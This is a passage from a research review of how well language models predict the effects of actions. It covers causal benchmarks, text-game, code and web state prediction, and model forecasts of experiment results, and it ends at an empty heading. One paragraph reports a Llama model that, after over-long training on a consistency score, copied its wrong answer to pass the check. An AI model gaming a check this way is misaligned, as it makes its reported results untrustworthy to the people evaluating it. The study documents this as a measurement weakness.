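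Each wrong option represented a particular type of mistake, which showed how models went wrong. On discovery questions, Gemini 3 Flash's most common mistake, at 46% of its errors, was choosing a true but irrelevant detail from the passage. On counterfactual questions, 51% of its errors were claims that the passage didn't support, and another 26% contradicted the passage or the question. In the heart example, an unsupported answer says that the procedure would reduce mortality by 50%.

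METER therefore mainly measures whether a model applies the causal relations in a passage without adding its own. Li and colleagues removed cause-and-effect pairs that leading models could link without reading the passage. This helps separate reasoning from recall, but the outside knowledge that counts as an error in METER may be essential in a forecast. For example, a model predicting the effects of restarting a server may need to know about some that an engineer's description of the server leaves out.

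The three levels also mean different things in different benchmarks. Finding a stated cause was the easiest task in METER, whereas observational questions in CLadder, which involve probabilities, were the hardest for Yu and Zhou's small models. *CCRV-Bench* (2026), which uses images, reports that models were fairly stable at identifying visible causes but less reliable at inferring unseen or altered outcomes. In the baseline condition, however, Claude Opus 4.7 scored higher on predicting the results of interventions (92.7) than on finding causes (89.7).

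### Undoing a change

*Better Think Thrice* (Lin, Xu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a test called double counterfactual consistency, which needs no answer key. The model answers a question, changes one of the question's conditions and answers again, then reverses the change and answers a third time. It passes if the first and third answers match.

In one example, a shop sells 40 televisions, of which a quarter are smart TVs, an eighth are analogue and the rest are OLED. The model Phi-4 correctly calculated that 25 were OLED. It then produced a scenario in which a promotion raised smart TV sales by five while total sales stayed at 40, which left 20 OLED sets. When it removed the promotion from the scenario, the answer returned to 25.

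Phi-4 failed on a question about a woman who owns 62 toys, 48 of which are not balls. It correctly calculated that she had 14 balls, and that she would have 22 if the total were 70. But when it restored the total to 62, it also introduced a miscount of her stuffed animals and got 16 instead of 14. Its arithmetic was right each time, but it added a new change when it should only have undone the old one. A consequence predictor could make the same mistake when comparing two plans if it changed a background condition along with the action.

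Lin and colleagues tested six small open models, none larger than Phi-4. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, most models were accurate more often than they were consistent. On short programming problems, the reverse was generally true. Resampling until the first and third answers matched took about four attempts on average. Resampling generally improved accuracy on altered mathematics problems, though Qwen models did worse on one type unless the researchers removed the worked examples. On altered programming problems, it helped only the Llama models.

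The test doesn't check the second answer, so a model can pass by ignoring the change and giving the same answer three times. World models that ignore their action input would pass too. A model can also copy its first answer, because it writes all three in one continuous response. Lin and colleagues saw this after they trained a Llama model on the consistency score for longer than they recommend. The correct answer to one question was 0, but the model answered 55. After the reversal, it wrote that it couldn't determine the answer, then gave 55 again and passed. The researchers suggest generating the steps separately where copying is a concern, but that would not catch a model that ignores the change.

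### Open questions with no answer key

*The Illusion of What If* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) presents WhatIfBench, a set of 220 questions adapted from websites such as *xkcd What If* and AlternateHistory. One question is what would have happened if the United States had used female combat pilots in the Second World War. Nobody can check such an answer against a real outcome, so Wang and colleagues grade the explanation in two ways and average the results.

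For the process score, GPT-5.4 breaks an answer into claims and draws a graph of the links between them. It then judges whether the answer explicitly states each causal link, and the score is the share of causal links that are explicitly stated. For the rubric score, GPT-5.4 grades the answer from 1 to 10 on criteria written for that question. An answer about the pilots received 3, 5, 6, 6 and 5 on its five criteria, or 50% of the possible points. It lost the most points for not explaining what earlier change in American society could have led the military to accept women as combat pilots.

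| Model | Process score | Rubric score | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 65.94% | 63.31% | 64.62% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 63.39% | 54.82% | 59.11% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 60.43% | 52.24% | 56.33% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 55.78% | 54.50% | 55.12% |
| Qwen3-Max | 58.07% | 46.45% | 52.26% |
| GLM-5.1 | 54.07% | 49.92% | 51.99% |

Wang and colleagues also classified the faults in answers that scored below 60. An answer could have several faults.

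| Fault | Meaning | GPT-5.5's weak answers | Claude Opus 4.7's weak answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal gap | A link lacks support or skips a step | 49.3% | 60.6% |
| Fragmentation | The chain of consequences breaks off | 42.0% | 41.3% |
| Missing mechanism | The answer doesn't explain how an effect comes about | 18.8% | 34.9% |
| Rubric misalignment | The answer misses something the question requires | 15.9% | 27.5% |
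| Premise drift | The answer departs from the supposed change | 14.5% | 30.3% |

Causal gaps were the most common fault in all six models. Premise drift may be more dangerous for someone judging a plan, because the forecast then describes a different action from the one proposed. The percentages cover only weak answers, so they don't show how often each fault occurs overall.

The process score doesn't measure whether a causal claim is true. Suppose an answer says that without the Moon, tides would double because the Sun would pull harder on the oceans. The claim is false, but the link is explicit, so it should pass. A true link can fail if the answer only implies it. GPT-5.4 may also attribute to the answer a link it never made and then reject that link, which unfairly lowers the model's score. Human checkers judged 88.7% to 92.3% of the links valid.

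GPT-5.4 graded GPT-5.5, but bias towards models from the same company doesn't explain the ranking. When Wang and colleagues repeated the grading with Claude Sonnet 5, all six models ranked in the same order, and the final scores changed by an average of only 0.63 points. GPT-5.5's score rose slightly, to 65.06%. The original scores also agreed fairly well with those of human graders, with a correlation of 0.83, compared with 0.94 between the humans.

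However, the ranking may partly reflect general ability. Among the six models, its rank correlation with a broad index of model performance was 0.94. In *CausalGame* (2026), which tests language-model agents in games, the top two models ranked in the opposite order. Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 68.6, GPT-5.5 averaged 58.4, and GPT-5 mini scored 58.3.

Even results on the same benchmark can conflict. Wang and colleagues report that GPT-5.5 scored 83.57% on CounterBench, a set of formal counterfactual questions, and that the other five models scored between 77% and 86%. Clarke and colleagues report that models with high CLadder scores did no better than chance on CounterBench. Different prompts or reasoning settings could explain the disagreement, so neither result is a reliable estimate of what current models can do.

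### What the questions supply

The restart problem would be easy as a CLadder question. The question would specify that trouble influences both restarts and outages, then give the outage rates with and without trouble. Restarts halve the risk in either state, so the answer to "Does a restart increase the chance of an outage?" is no. A consequence predictor with only the logs would first have to hypothesize that something like trouble exists. METER's passages also supply the causal relations a model needs, and mathematics problems include their own rules.

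Without the trouble column, the correct answer is that the question can't be answered from the logs. CLadder accepts only yes or no, so a model that detected the problem would still have to guess. Corr2Cause tests whether a conclusion follows, but only in cases without hidden variables. A benchmark closer to the engineer's problem would mix questions that can be answered from the given data with questions that can't, and give credit for telling them apart.

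WhatIfBench requires the model to infer the causal relations, but it has no observed outcomes to compare with the answers. A model that predicts that restarting a service will corrupt its database could get a high process score by explaining each step clearly, even if the restart would do no harm.

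## Simulating state changes in text games, code and web pages

In text games, code and web pages, a tester can see what an action does by running the program. The tester gives a language model the current state and an action, asks for the next state, and compares the answer with the real one. The action might be turning on a tap in a text game, running a line of code that changes some variables, or making a click that changes a web page. This task is close to a consequence predictor's job, since the model has to work out for itself what will change.

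### Text games

Wang, Todd and colleagues (2024), in *Can Language Models Serve as Text-Based World Simulators?*, built ByteSized32-State-Prediction, a test containing 76,369 transitions from 31 text games about everyday and scientific tasks. Each state lists every object in the game and its properties, such as a cup's contents or the temperature of a bath. The researchers tested GPT-4 on 2,954 transitions and counted an answer as correct only if the whole predicted state was right.

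They distinguished an action's direct effect from what the game then does by itself. For example, turning on a tap directly changes only the tap, and the game then fills the cup underneath. The table gives GPT-4's accuracy when writing out the full state, for transitions in which something changed.

| Rules of the game in the prompt | Direct effects | Changes the game then makes | Both in one step |
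|---|---|---|---|
| Written by a person | 77.1% | 38.6% | 59.9% |
| Written by a language model | 76.1% | 44.1% | 59.0% |
| None | 70.8% | 24.4% | 54.1% |

Scores are higher in the last column than in the one before it because many actions have only direct effects. The highest score in that column, 59.9%, was GPT-4's best for complete transitions that involved a change.

The rules helped most with the changes the game makes by itself, so some of the errors came from not knowing how the game works. But even with the rules, GPT-4 got more than half of these changes wrong. Its errors were concentrated in properties that require arithmetic, common sense or scientific knowledge, such as temperature. When it had to predict everything in one step, it also failed to update some properties that it could update correctly when it predicted the game's own changes separately. A consequence predictor that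 makes this error would predict that the tap is on but not that the sink overflows.

Four of the researchers took the test on five games where GPT-4 had done especially badly. They averaged 80%, compared with 49% for GPT-4 on the same transitions. The choice of games exaggerates the human advantage, but the result shows that people can solve most of these problems with the information given.

### A high score for predicting no change

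Many actions in these games change nothing, such as opening a door that is already open. In *RLVR-World*, Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025) reported accuracy separately for actions that changed the game state and actions that did not. They first trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on answers written by a larger model. They then used reinforcement learning, in which the model tries several answers and training favours those that match the real next state. They rewarded one version only for completely correct answers and trained another with a reward designed for this task.

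| Model | Nothing changes | Something changes | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model after the first stage | 38.9% | 24.2% | 32.9% |
| With all-or-nothing reward | 73.6% | 33.1% | 57.0% |
| With task-specific reward | 83.7% | 33.8% | 63.2% |
| GPT-4 | 73.9% | 51.6% | 64.8% |

The small model was still far behind GPT-4 when an action had an effect, although its overall score was almost as high. Judging by the three columns, nothing changes in about 59% of the test cases, so a program that returned the state it received would score about 59% overall, higher than the model with the all-or-nothing reward. Of the 30 points that the task-specific reward added to the overall score, about 26 came from cases in which nothing changed.

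This problem would probably be worse with real systems, because restarting one service leaves most of a company's other services unchanged. A predictor could describe nearly all of them correctly and still miss the one that fails. Its usefulness for a decision depends on how accurately it predicts what changes and how often it predicts changes that don't happen.

### Newer models and fine-tuning

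In *From Word to World*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested later models in several text environments. ALFWorld simulates household tasks, SciWorld simulates science experiments, WebShop simulates an online shop, and TextWorld generates text adventures. The scores are again for exact matches.

| Model | ALFWorld | SciWorld | TextWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, no examples | 35.1% | 13.1% | 9.2% | 46.1% |
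| GPT-5, three examples | 67.1% | 49.4% | 44.3% | 65.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, three examples | 77.0% | 73.1% | 49.1% | 56.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned | 99.9% | 98.6% | 70.6% | 79.1% |

GPT-5's accuracy in ALFWorld almost doubled when it was given three examples. Three examples are too few to teach it much about kitchens, so it probably learned the wording of the game's replies from them. Under exact matching, a correct prediction in different words counts as an error, so Li and colleagues say the TextWorld scores are lower bounds.

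The fine-tuned model had only 7 billion parameters but was trained on 40,000 recorded sessions in each of the first three environments and 70,000 in WebShop. It also generalized to new room layouts and room types in ALFWorld. Fine-tuning may work less well for new kinds of action. *StateCraft* (2026), which adds a written record of the state to a video world model, reports that fine-tuning raised the accuracy of Qwen3.5-0.8B, a very small language model, from 0.48 to 0.86 on held-out examples of the training task. On operations absent from training, such as deleting every file whose name starts with A, the fine-tuned model scored 0.00, while the original model scored 1.00 with a few examples in its prompt.

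### Predicting what code does

A self-contained program is a favourable case for prediction because its code and input determine every later state. In *CWM*, Meta's FAIR CodeGen Team (2025) trained a language model, Code World Model, on records of running programs as well as ordinary code. The team ran more than 120 million Python functions and recorded the local variables after each line. For example, if x is 3 and the program runs y = x + 1, the next recorded state contains y = 4. The model learns to predict the next state and the next line the program will run.

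The team measured the benefit of these records with smaller models of 8 billion parameters. The records raised accuracy at predicting the output of short functions from 44.6% to 73.9%. But they did not make the models better at fixing real software bugs, as measured by SWE-bench Verified, where the score went from 18.6% to 18.4%. That score rose to 22.1% when the team added recordings of software agents at work.

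Current models predict short program runs well. *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs* (Chen, Bucur and colleagues, 2026) presents 400 test cases based on 371 Python and C++ programs. The models had to predict exact outputs, and they could reason but not run code. Each case had one input that led to a short run and another that led to a longer one. In one example, a loop ran 5 times with the first input and 1,002 times with the second. The models also had to give the values of selected variables partway through the longer run and just after the loop.

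| Model | Output, short run | Output, longer run | Variables during the loop | Variables after the loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 93.0% | 77.0% | 65.5% | 63.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 91.5% | 71.0% | 52.8% | 39.8% |
| GLM-5.3 | 87.2% | 64.5% | 36.2% | 33.2% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 82.0% | 44.2% | 16.5% | 14.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, minimal reasoning | 46.2% | 32.9% | 7.8% | 12.6% |

GPT-5.6 Sol was much less accurate when it had little room to reason, so these predictions depend heavily on working through the steps. Chen and colleagues warn that the drop between the first two columns doesn't measure the effect of length alone. The longer input can also make the program take different branches and produce larger numbers. Across all settings, the longer input turned 528 correct answers on the Python programs into wrong ones and 147 wrong answers into correct ones. The variable questions differ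 in format as well as difficulty.

Most of the programs came from programming contests, and the models may have seen some of them in training. The one routine from a widely used software library was far harder. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 6 of 120 questions about it correctly, and the other settings answered none correctly.

### How errors accumulate over many steps

If a model predicts each step correctly with probability p, and its errors are independent, the probability that it gets all n steps right is pⁿ. Wang and colleagues apply this formula to GPT-4's best score, 59.9%, and find that only about 0.6% of ten-step forecasts (0.599¹⁰) would be entirely correct. To have a 90% chance of predicting every step of a 50-step plan correctly, a model needs a per-step accuracy of 0.9^(1/50), or about 99.8%, which allows one error in about 475 steps.

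Real errors are often not independent, so the formula can overestimate or underestimate accuracy. Rahmani (2026), in *Debugging code world models*, found a case where it overestimates. He selected text-editing functions that Code World Model handled well individually, with an average accuracy of 95.3%, and nested them so that each function worked on the result of the previous one. The last column gives the accuracy per function that would produce the observed result if errors were independent.

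| Nested functions | Expected from 95.3% per function | Observed | Implied accuracy per function |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 91% | 75% | 87% |
| 3 | 87% | 58% | 83% |
| 4 | 82% | 39% | 79% |
| 5 | 79% | 25% | 76% |

The 95.3% is probably a little too high, because Rahmani kept only functions that the model got right at least nine times out of ten, and it may have passed some of them by luck. This selection can't explain why the implied accuracy keeps falling. According to Rahmani, it falls because language models read text in chunks of several characters and each edit can change how the text divides into chunks, so later functions receive input that is harder for the model to read. With numbers, lists and other data that aren't text, the model made no errors in 70 tests at a depth of five.

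For ordinary short functions, the formula underestimates accuracy. Code World Model predicted 96.9% of individual states exactly, and its predicted runs had roughly 20 steps, judging by their length. If errors were independent, about 53% of the runs would contain no wrong state, but 88.0% ended with the right output. Errors may be concentrated in a few difficult programs, or some wrong values may not affect the output. A model can also skip the steps if it recognises the algorithm or finds a formula for the result, and a longer run is then not necessarily harder.

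Accuracy also depends on whether the model is given the actions or has to produce them itself. Rahmani had Code World Model track five variables while a program repeatedly shuffled their values. Its accuracy collapsed beyond 64 steps, mostly because it wrote down a wrong next command, which made every later state wrong. When Rahmani supplied the correct command at each step, the model was still right 90% of the time after 128 steps. This is encouraging for forecasts of a fixed plan, which already lists the actions, but less so for forecasts that must also predict what other people or programs will do between those actions.

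One-step accuracy can misrank environments by how well a world model's simulated sessions carry over to the real environment. Li and colleagues let agents complete whole sessions inside the fine-tuned world model, then replayed the same actions in the real environment. They divided the replays' success rate by the agents' success rate when working directly in the real environment. The average ratio was 0.92 in TextWorld and 0.67 in WebShop, although the world model's one-step accuracy was higher in WebShop. Differences in wording lower one-step accuracy in TextWorld but needn't make a plan fail. In WebShop, the model had to invent search results, so agents could base plans on products that the shop didn't sell. When the researchers supplied real search results at the start, the ratio for the GPT-4o agent rose from 0.56 to nearly 1.

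*Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey of text world models, cites less encouraging results on longer forecasts from ENACT, a test in simulated physical settings. Leading models performed near chance when they had to predict the results of several actions in a row, while people remained highly accurate.

### Web pages and the agents that use the predictions

A web agent is a program that carries out tasks on websites. It can use a world model to compare possible clicks before choosing one. A language model predicts the result of each click, a second model scores the results, and the agent takes the click with the best score. *World-Model-Augmented Web Agents with Action Correction* (2026) traces this approach to two systems, WMA and WebDreamer.

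WebDreamer predicts a short description of the next page, while a later system, WebWorld, generates the page's full structure. *Discriminative World Models for Web Agents* (2026) points out that a short description may leave out the one change that distinguishes the results of two clicks, and that this change may be hard to find among the hundreds of unchanged items in a full page.

Developers also measure accuracy in different ways, which makes the systems hard to compare. *WebWorld* (2026) uses GPT-4o to judge whether a predicted page reflects the effect of the action, and to pick the more realistic of the predicted and real pages. The second score is a weak measure of whether the model predicts consequences correctly, since a realistic page may show the result of a different click.

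Better predictions don't always help an agent much. Wu and colleagues trained their small model to list the items on a page that a click would change. Reinforcement learning raised its F1 score, which penalises both missed changes and false ones, from 49.9% to 65.1%. The success rate of an agent that used these predictions rose only from 12.1% to 14.3%. The agent also depends on the model that proposes the clicks and the model that scores the results, and even a perfect prediction can't help if none of the proposed clicks is right.

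Some researchers therefore train the world model on what the agent needs. *Beyond State Consistency* (2026) argues that a predicted page is good enough if the agent would make the same decision as on the real page. *Discriminative World Models for Web Agents* instead tests whether a prediction identifies the effect of a particular click. A judge sees the prediction and two real pages, reached by different clicks from the same starting page, and has to pick the page that followed the click in question. A model that always predicted an unchanged page would do no better than chance unless one of the clicks did nothing. The model trained on this task matched pages more accurately than earlier models and helped an agent complete more tasks.

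Li and colleagues used a world model more like a safety check. In WebShop, checking out ends the session, and the agent can't undo a wrong purchase. Before checking out, the agent used the world model to predict whether the purchase would succeed, and it kept shopping if the model predicted failure. With up to two checks, GPT-4-turbo's success rate rose from 17.7% to 33.3%, but GPT-5's rose only from 51.0% to 53.3% and Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 61.0% to 62.0%. Allowing 50 checks was usually no better than allowing a few. The experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from accurate predictions, because a prediction of failure also gives the agent more time to find the right product.

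### Where confounding can and cannot enter

Confounding can't explain GPT-4's errors in ByteSized32, because the model receives the complete state and the researchers recorded every valid action at each step along a winning path instead of relying on a player's choices. The errors must come from gaps in the model's knowledge of the game or from failures to track the state. Confounding also can't explain errors on a program whose code and input are both in the prompt. These tests therefore measure ordinary prediction error, and a perfect score wouldn't show that a model can handle confounded records.

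Websites are different because a page shows only part of the data stored on the server. *DynaWeb* (2026), for example, trains a model on recorded browsing sessions to predict the next visible page from the current one and the action. But the result of a click may also depend on stock levels, account settings or another user's recent edit. As with the robot arm's unmeasured friction, these hidden facts confound the log only if whoever clicked knew something about them.

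Suppose a shop's page says that a payment failed and offers a "Retry" button. In 30% of cases, the customer's bank has since unblocked the card and usually texted the customer to say so. Customers press the button 90% of the time if the card is unblocked and 10% if it isn't. A retry succeeds 95% of the time if the card is unblocked and 5% if it isn't. Of 1,000 customers, 340 retry and 260 of them succeed, so a model trained on the log predicts success 76% of the time. An agent that always retries, without knowing about the text message, would succeed only 32% of the time (0.3 × 95% + 0.7 × 5%).

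Logs made by software agents should have less of this problem. Li and colleagues' WebShop training sessions, for example, came from GPT-4o, which saw only the pages. Such logs, however, contain few of the actions that a weaker agent would take. In SciWorld, replacing GPT-4o's sessions with a mixture from four agents raised the replay ratio for GPT-4o-mini from 0.49 to 0.81.

Comparing different clicks from the same page reduces the risk of confounding but doesn't remove it. To find such comparisons, *Discriminative World Models for Web Agents* merged recorded sessions wherever their visible pages matched, which gave 7,730 pages with more than one recorded action. But two matching pages can still have different data behind them on the server. In the payment example, customers who retry and customers who give up see the same page, but most who retry have unblocked cards and most who give up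 don't. None of these web studies measured how much such hidden differences distort a model's forecasts.

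## Forecasts checked against real experiments

A randomised experiment can reveal confounding in a forecast that looks accurate on held-out logs. In the payment example, retries for customers picked at random would succeed far less often than those in the log.

Researchers have seldom tested models of human responses this way. *The Social World Model Evaluation Gap* (Jiang and Wang, 2026) audited 113 works on social world models, which predict how another person or agent will respond to a proposed move. It looked for evaluations in which the researchers or the system chose the action, a real person responded, and someone scored the model's forecast of that response. The main evaluations of nine works met the first two conditions, and only two of those also met the third. One of the two studied a tutoring program, and the other studied people's trust in a robot. None of the 25 works on language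 models contained a qualifying experiment. Both qualifying studies turned up only in a late, targeted search, so these figures describe the sample and not the whole field.

There is more evidence about groups, because published trials have measured the average effects of many interventions and researchers can compare a model's forecasts with those averages.

### Simulated survey respondents

In *Large Language Models Can Predict the Results of Social Science Experiments* (*Nature*, 2026), Ashwini Ashokkumar, Luke Hewitt and colleagues tested GPT-4 on 70 preregistered survey experiments, which measured 469 effects in nationally representative samples totaling 119,330 Americans.

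GPT-4 received the materials and response scales of each experiment, along with profiles of invented participants. According to *Der berechenbare Mensch*, a report on the study in the German newspaper taz, the profiles gave each person's age, education, ethnicity, gender, party and political outlook. The model estimated how such people would answer in each condition, and the difference between conditions was the predicted effect. For example, if simulated people rate a policy 4.6 out of 7 after reading a message and 4.3 without reading it, the predicted effect is 0.3 points.

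The predicted effects correlated strongly with the measured ones and were about as accurate as people's pooled forecasts. *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, an earlier version of the study by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, reports a correlation of 0.85 for a slightly different set of 476 effects. The correlation remained high for experiments that had not been published or posted by GPT-4's training cutoff, so the model can't simply have been recalling the results.

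The predicted effect sizes were much less accurate. Bickley, an academic at Queensland University of Technology who wrote a commentary on the study, says that GPT-4's estimates were about twice as large as the real effects. Suppose four messages raise support for a policy by 1, 2, 3 and 4 percentage points, and a model predicts 2, 4, 6 and 8. The correlation is perfect, but each forecast is wrong by the size of the effect, so the mean squared error is 7.5, the same as for a program that always predicts no effect. The forecasts would help someone choose the best message, but not decide whether any of them is worth its cost.

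People's forecasts were also too large, according to taz. Publication bias may have contributed to both, since people and models learn from a literature that favours positive results. Bickley also notes that combining GPT-4's forecasts with people's was more accurate than using either alone. Combining can cancel only the errors that the two don't share, so any common bias would remain.

Ashokkumar and colleagues also tested the model on 15 megastudies, large studies that compare many interventions at once, covering 606 effects. The correlations were lower than for the surveys but similar to those of pooled expert forecasts. According to taz, these studies include field experiments, which measure what people do in everyday settings. Simulated questionnaire answers may predict such behaviour less well than they predict real questionnaire answers.

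A simulation can also introduce its own confounding. *The AI interviewer*, a paper on interviews conducted by language models, mentions researchers' warnings about confounding when models stand in for participants. Suppose a developer simulates shoppers who see a coffee priced at $3 or $6. A real shop could set the price by coin flip and keep everything else the same. In the simulation, the price is part of the prompt, and the model may infer from $6 that the shop is in a wealthy district. It would then predict how shoppers behave in places that charge $6, which is P(Y | A=a), instead of how they respond when this shop raises its price.

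### Predicting only the direction

Chen, Hu and Lu (2025) gave models an easier task in *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models*. They used Claude to extract the designs and conclusions of 276 field experiments published in leading economics journals between 2000 and 2024. For each of 1,261 conclusions, they had Claude write one alternative with the opposite direction and one with no relationship. They then gave a GPT model the design and had it choose among the original and the two alternatives, 20 times per conclusion.

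GPT-4o chose correctly 78% of the time when it first had to identify the decisive features of the experiment, and 75% of the time otherwise. Random guessing would score 33%, but someone who assumed that a published economics experiment had probably found an effect, and picked the more plausible direction, would do considerably better than that. Chen and colleagues compared several GPT models with each other but not with a simple rule like this.

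Accuracy also varied widely across conclusions. The method was right nearly every time on 71% of them and almost never right on 18%, so asking the model repeatedly would do little to reveal its mistakes. If it was as consistent when wrong as when right, about 80% of its consistent answers were correct (71 out of 89), barely above its overall accuracy.

Chen and colleagues suggest that models struggle with topics such as ethnicity, social norms and ethical dilemmas, but their regressions only weakly support this. Topic and sentiment together explained at most 8% of the variation in accuracy, and less than 2% for GPT-4o at its best setting.

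They also found that accuracy was highest on papers from 2024, after GPT-4o's training cutoff of October 2023, and concluded that memorised results were not a major concern. But economics papers often circulate as working papers for years before publication, so GPT-4o may have been trained on some of these results.

### Forecasting trials before their results appear

Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, was much more careful about dates and asked AI to forecast the size of each effect. The study used public registrations and analysis plans, in which researchers describe an experiment before reporting its results. Of the 39 papers that met the initial requirements, 37 reported randomised experiments.

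Claude Opus 5 wrote questions from the plans without seeing the results, and GPT-6 Astra reviewed the questions. One question was by how many percentage points a set of pricing treatments would change the chance that a shop visitor bought something. The forecasting models received the plans and questions but had no web access. For each effect, they gave an average forecast and a range of possible values. Vivalt then converted effects to standard deviations (SD), so an effect of 0.1 SD is a tenth of the outcome's usual spread.

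Only 1,459 of the 14,103 questions, from 36 papers, could be matched closely to a reported result and passed the other checks. Each model was scored only on papers whose results came out after its cutoff. GPT-6 Astra's cutoff was the end of April 2026, which left 862 questions from 21 papers. The table gives the mean squared error on those questions.

| Forecast | Papers weighted equally | Questions weighted equally |
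|---|---|---|
| Always zero | 0.0400 | 0.0255 |
| Mean effect in the other papers | 0.0348 | 0.0254 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.0299 | 0.0244 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0233 | 0.0176 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.0226 | 0.0180 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.0226 | 0.0177 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.0235 | 0.0166 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.0213 | 0.0162 |

The first row is needed to judge the others because most effects were small, so a constant forecast of zero would often be close. Half of Astra's forecasts were within about 0.05 SD of the reported effect. Its squared error was 47% lower than that of the zero forecast with papers weighted equally, and 36% lower with questions weighted equally. GPT-5.1's advantage almost disappeared when questions were weighted equally.

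Some of the remaining error came from the trials. A trial only estimates the true effect τ, and its estimate has a standard error, SE. If the estimate is unbiased, a forecast f has an expected squared error of

(f − τ)² + SE²

Even a perfect forecast of the true effect would therefore appear to have an error of SE². Vivalt subtracted this amount for the 538 questions with a known standard error. Astra's error fell from 0.0236 to 0.0145, so nearly 40% of the original error was noise in the trial results. The error of the baseline, which always predicts zero, fell from 0.0474 to 0.0383. After this correction, Astra's error was 62% lower than the baseline's.

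Astra also overstated effects less than GPT-4 did in the survey study. When its forecast for one question was 0.10 SD higher than for another, the reported effect was about 0.086 SD higher on average. If its forecasts had always been twice the true effect, the difference would have been 0.05 SD. The two studies used different experiments and methods as well as different models, so the comparison doesn't establish that newer models have overcome the bias.

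The models were reasonably good at expressing uncertainty. For each result, they gave a range that was meant to have an 80% chance of containing it. The ranges from five of the six models contained 75–83% of the results, while GPT-5.1's contained 65%. A forecaster could achieve the right coverage just by knowing how much economic effects usually vary, without understanding any particular trial. Stronger evidence is that the models' errors were generally larger when their ranges were wider, though they could have partly inferred this from the planned sample sizes, because small trials produce noisier estimates.

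### Leaks, pilots and outliers

A result can become public long before the paper does, so Vivalt excluded papers whose results had appeared earlier in seminar abstracts, presentation slides or a report on the program. The models were also asked whether they recalled a result. They recognised some results from the excluded papers but none from the remaining papers.

Neither precaution can rule out an unnoticed leak, so Vivalt tested how much one could matter. A leaked result would probably produce an unusually accurate forecast, so the test removed the most accurately forecast papers, up to nearly half the sample. The models still had lower errors than the mean of the other papers.

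Some plans contained a more legitimate clue, the findings of a pilot study. For example, a plan for an experiment on nursing home admissions gave racial differences of 15, 11 and 20 percentage points for three outcomes. In the sample used for Astra, only three papers had plans with pilot findings, but they supplied 611 of the 862 questions. Without those papers, Astra's error was 0.023 with papers weighted equally, compared with 0.044 for always predicting zero. Its advantage doesn't depend on the pilots, but this comparison uses only 251 questions.

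A few papers with very large errors account for much of each model's average error. Leaving out any single paper changed Astra's error only slightly, to between 0.018 and 0.022, but 21 papers are too few to rank the newer models reliably.

A harder baseline to beat is the average of earlier trials of the same intervention. Vivalt used an older collection of development studies that covers 47 pairs of interventions and outcomes, such as cash transfers and school enrolment. Predicting each study from the others on the same pair gave a mean squared error of 0.095, or 0.035 after scaling the effects down to the size of those in Astra's sample. Astra's error of 0.021 is lower, but a gap this large could easily arise by chance (p = 0.12 for the scaled comparison), and the two errors come from different trials.

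### Experiments in the natural sciences

Forecasts look much less accurate in the natural sciences. *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) turned physics, chemistry and biology papers published after March 2025 into 405 questions. Each question requires predicting an experiment's result from a description of its set-up and measurements. Fifteen models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, answered without web access and got 14–26% right. Experts got about 20% right on questions in their own specialities.

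About 40% of the questions were multiple choice, with three or four options, and the rest required a number within an accepted range or a written answer. If each multiple-choice question had one correct option, a program that guessed on these and got the rest wrong would score 10–13%, only slightly below the weakest models. Accuracy fell when the researchers removed the options from the multiple-choice questions and asked for written answers.

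The models and experts also rated, from 1 to 5, how feasible it was to predict each outcome without running the experiment. The models were right about 20% of the time whatever rating they gave, and their confidence ratings were no more informative. The experts' accuracy rose from about 5% on questions they rated 1 to about 80% on those they rated 5. Since the experts were right on only about 20% of questions overall, they can have given the top rating to at most a quarter of them.

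The models also did better on questions that the experts considered feasible to predict. The experts' ratings therefore identified outcomes that were easier for both, while the models' own ratings did not. A laboratory could skip some experiments by relying on an expert's most confident predictions, but the models' ratings would not help it decide which ones to skip.

Giving the models a list of relevant facts compiled by experts raised accuracy by about 3 percentage points on average. Lists that the models generated usually lowered it. The experts' lists helped even though the models had already learned most of the facts on them, so part of the models' difficulty was identifying which facts mattered.

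### Why the results seem to disagree

| Study | Models | Prediction | Result | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ashokkumar and colleagues | Mainly GPT-4 | Size of effects in surveys | Correlation of 0.85 in the earlier version | Similar to pooled human forecasts |
| Chen and colleagues | GPT-4o | Direction of published findings | 78% correct | 33% for guessing |
| Vivalt | GPT-6 Astra | Size of effects, mostly in economic trials | Mean squared error of 0.021 | 0.040 for always predicting zero |
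| Sehwag and colleagues | 15 models up to GPT-5.2 | Results in the natural sciences | 14–26% correct | About 20% for experts |

Much of the disagreement in the table comes from differences in scoring. The forecasts of 2, 4, 6 and 8 points for the four messages would have a perfect correlation with the true values and the right direction every time. By mean squared error, they would be no better than predicting zero for every message. If only forecasts within 20% of the true value counted as correct, all four would be wrong.

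The results are more consistent when the models are compared with people. Language models were about as accurate as experts in both *SciPredict* and the megastudies, and GPT-4 matched pooled human forecasts on the surveys. Scores in *SciPredict* were low mainly because the questions were hard, as the researchers wanted tasks that would separate strong models from weak ones.

Forecast accuracy also depends on the subject. A trial in economics averages over many people, and its effects usually fall within a narrow range around zero. A chemistry question may ask for a measurement with no such default value, and the experts in *SciPredict* answered only 9% of the chemistry questions correctly. Models can still forecast some results in natural science. *Large language models outperform experts in predicting neuroscience discoveries* (Kara-Yakoubian, 2025) reports on a study in which models predicted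 results better than human experts.

The age of the models might explain some of the difference in how well they judged their own reliability. GPT-5.1, the oldest model in Vivalt's study, gave the least reliable ranges. But Claude Opus 4.6 gave good ranges, and it is only one version newer than Opus 4.5, the model in *SciPredict*. The question format probably matters too. A model can base a range for an effect on how widely such effects usually vary, while a rating from 1 to 5 doesn't correspond to a fixed amount of error.

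### What accurate forecasts show

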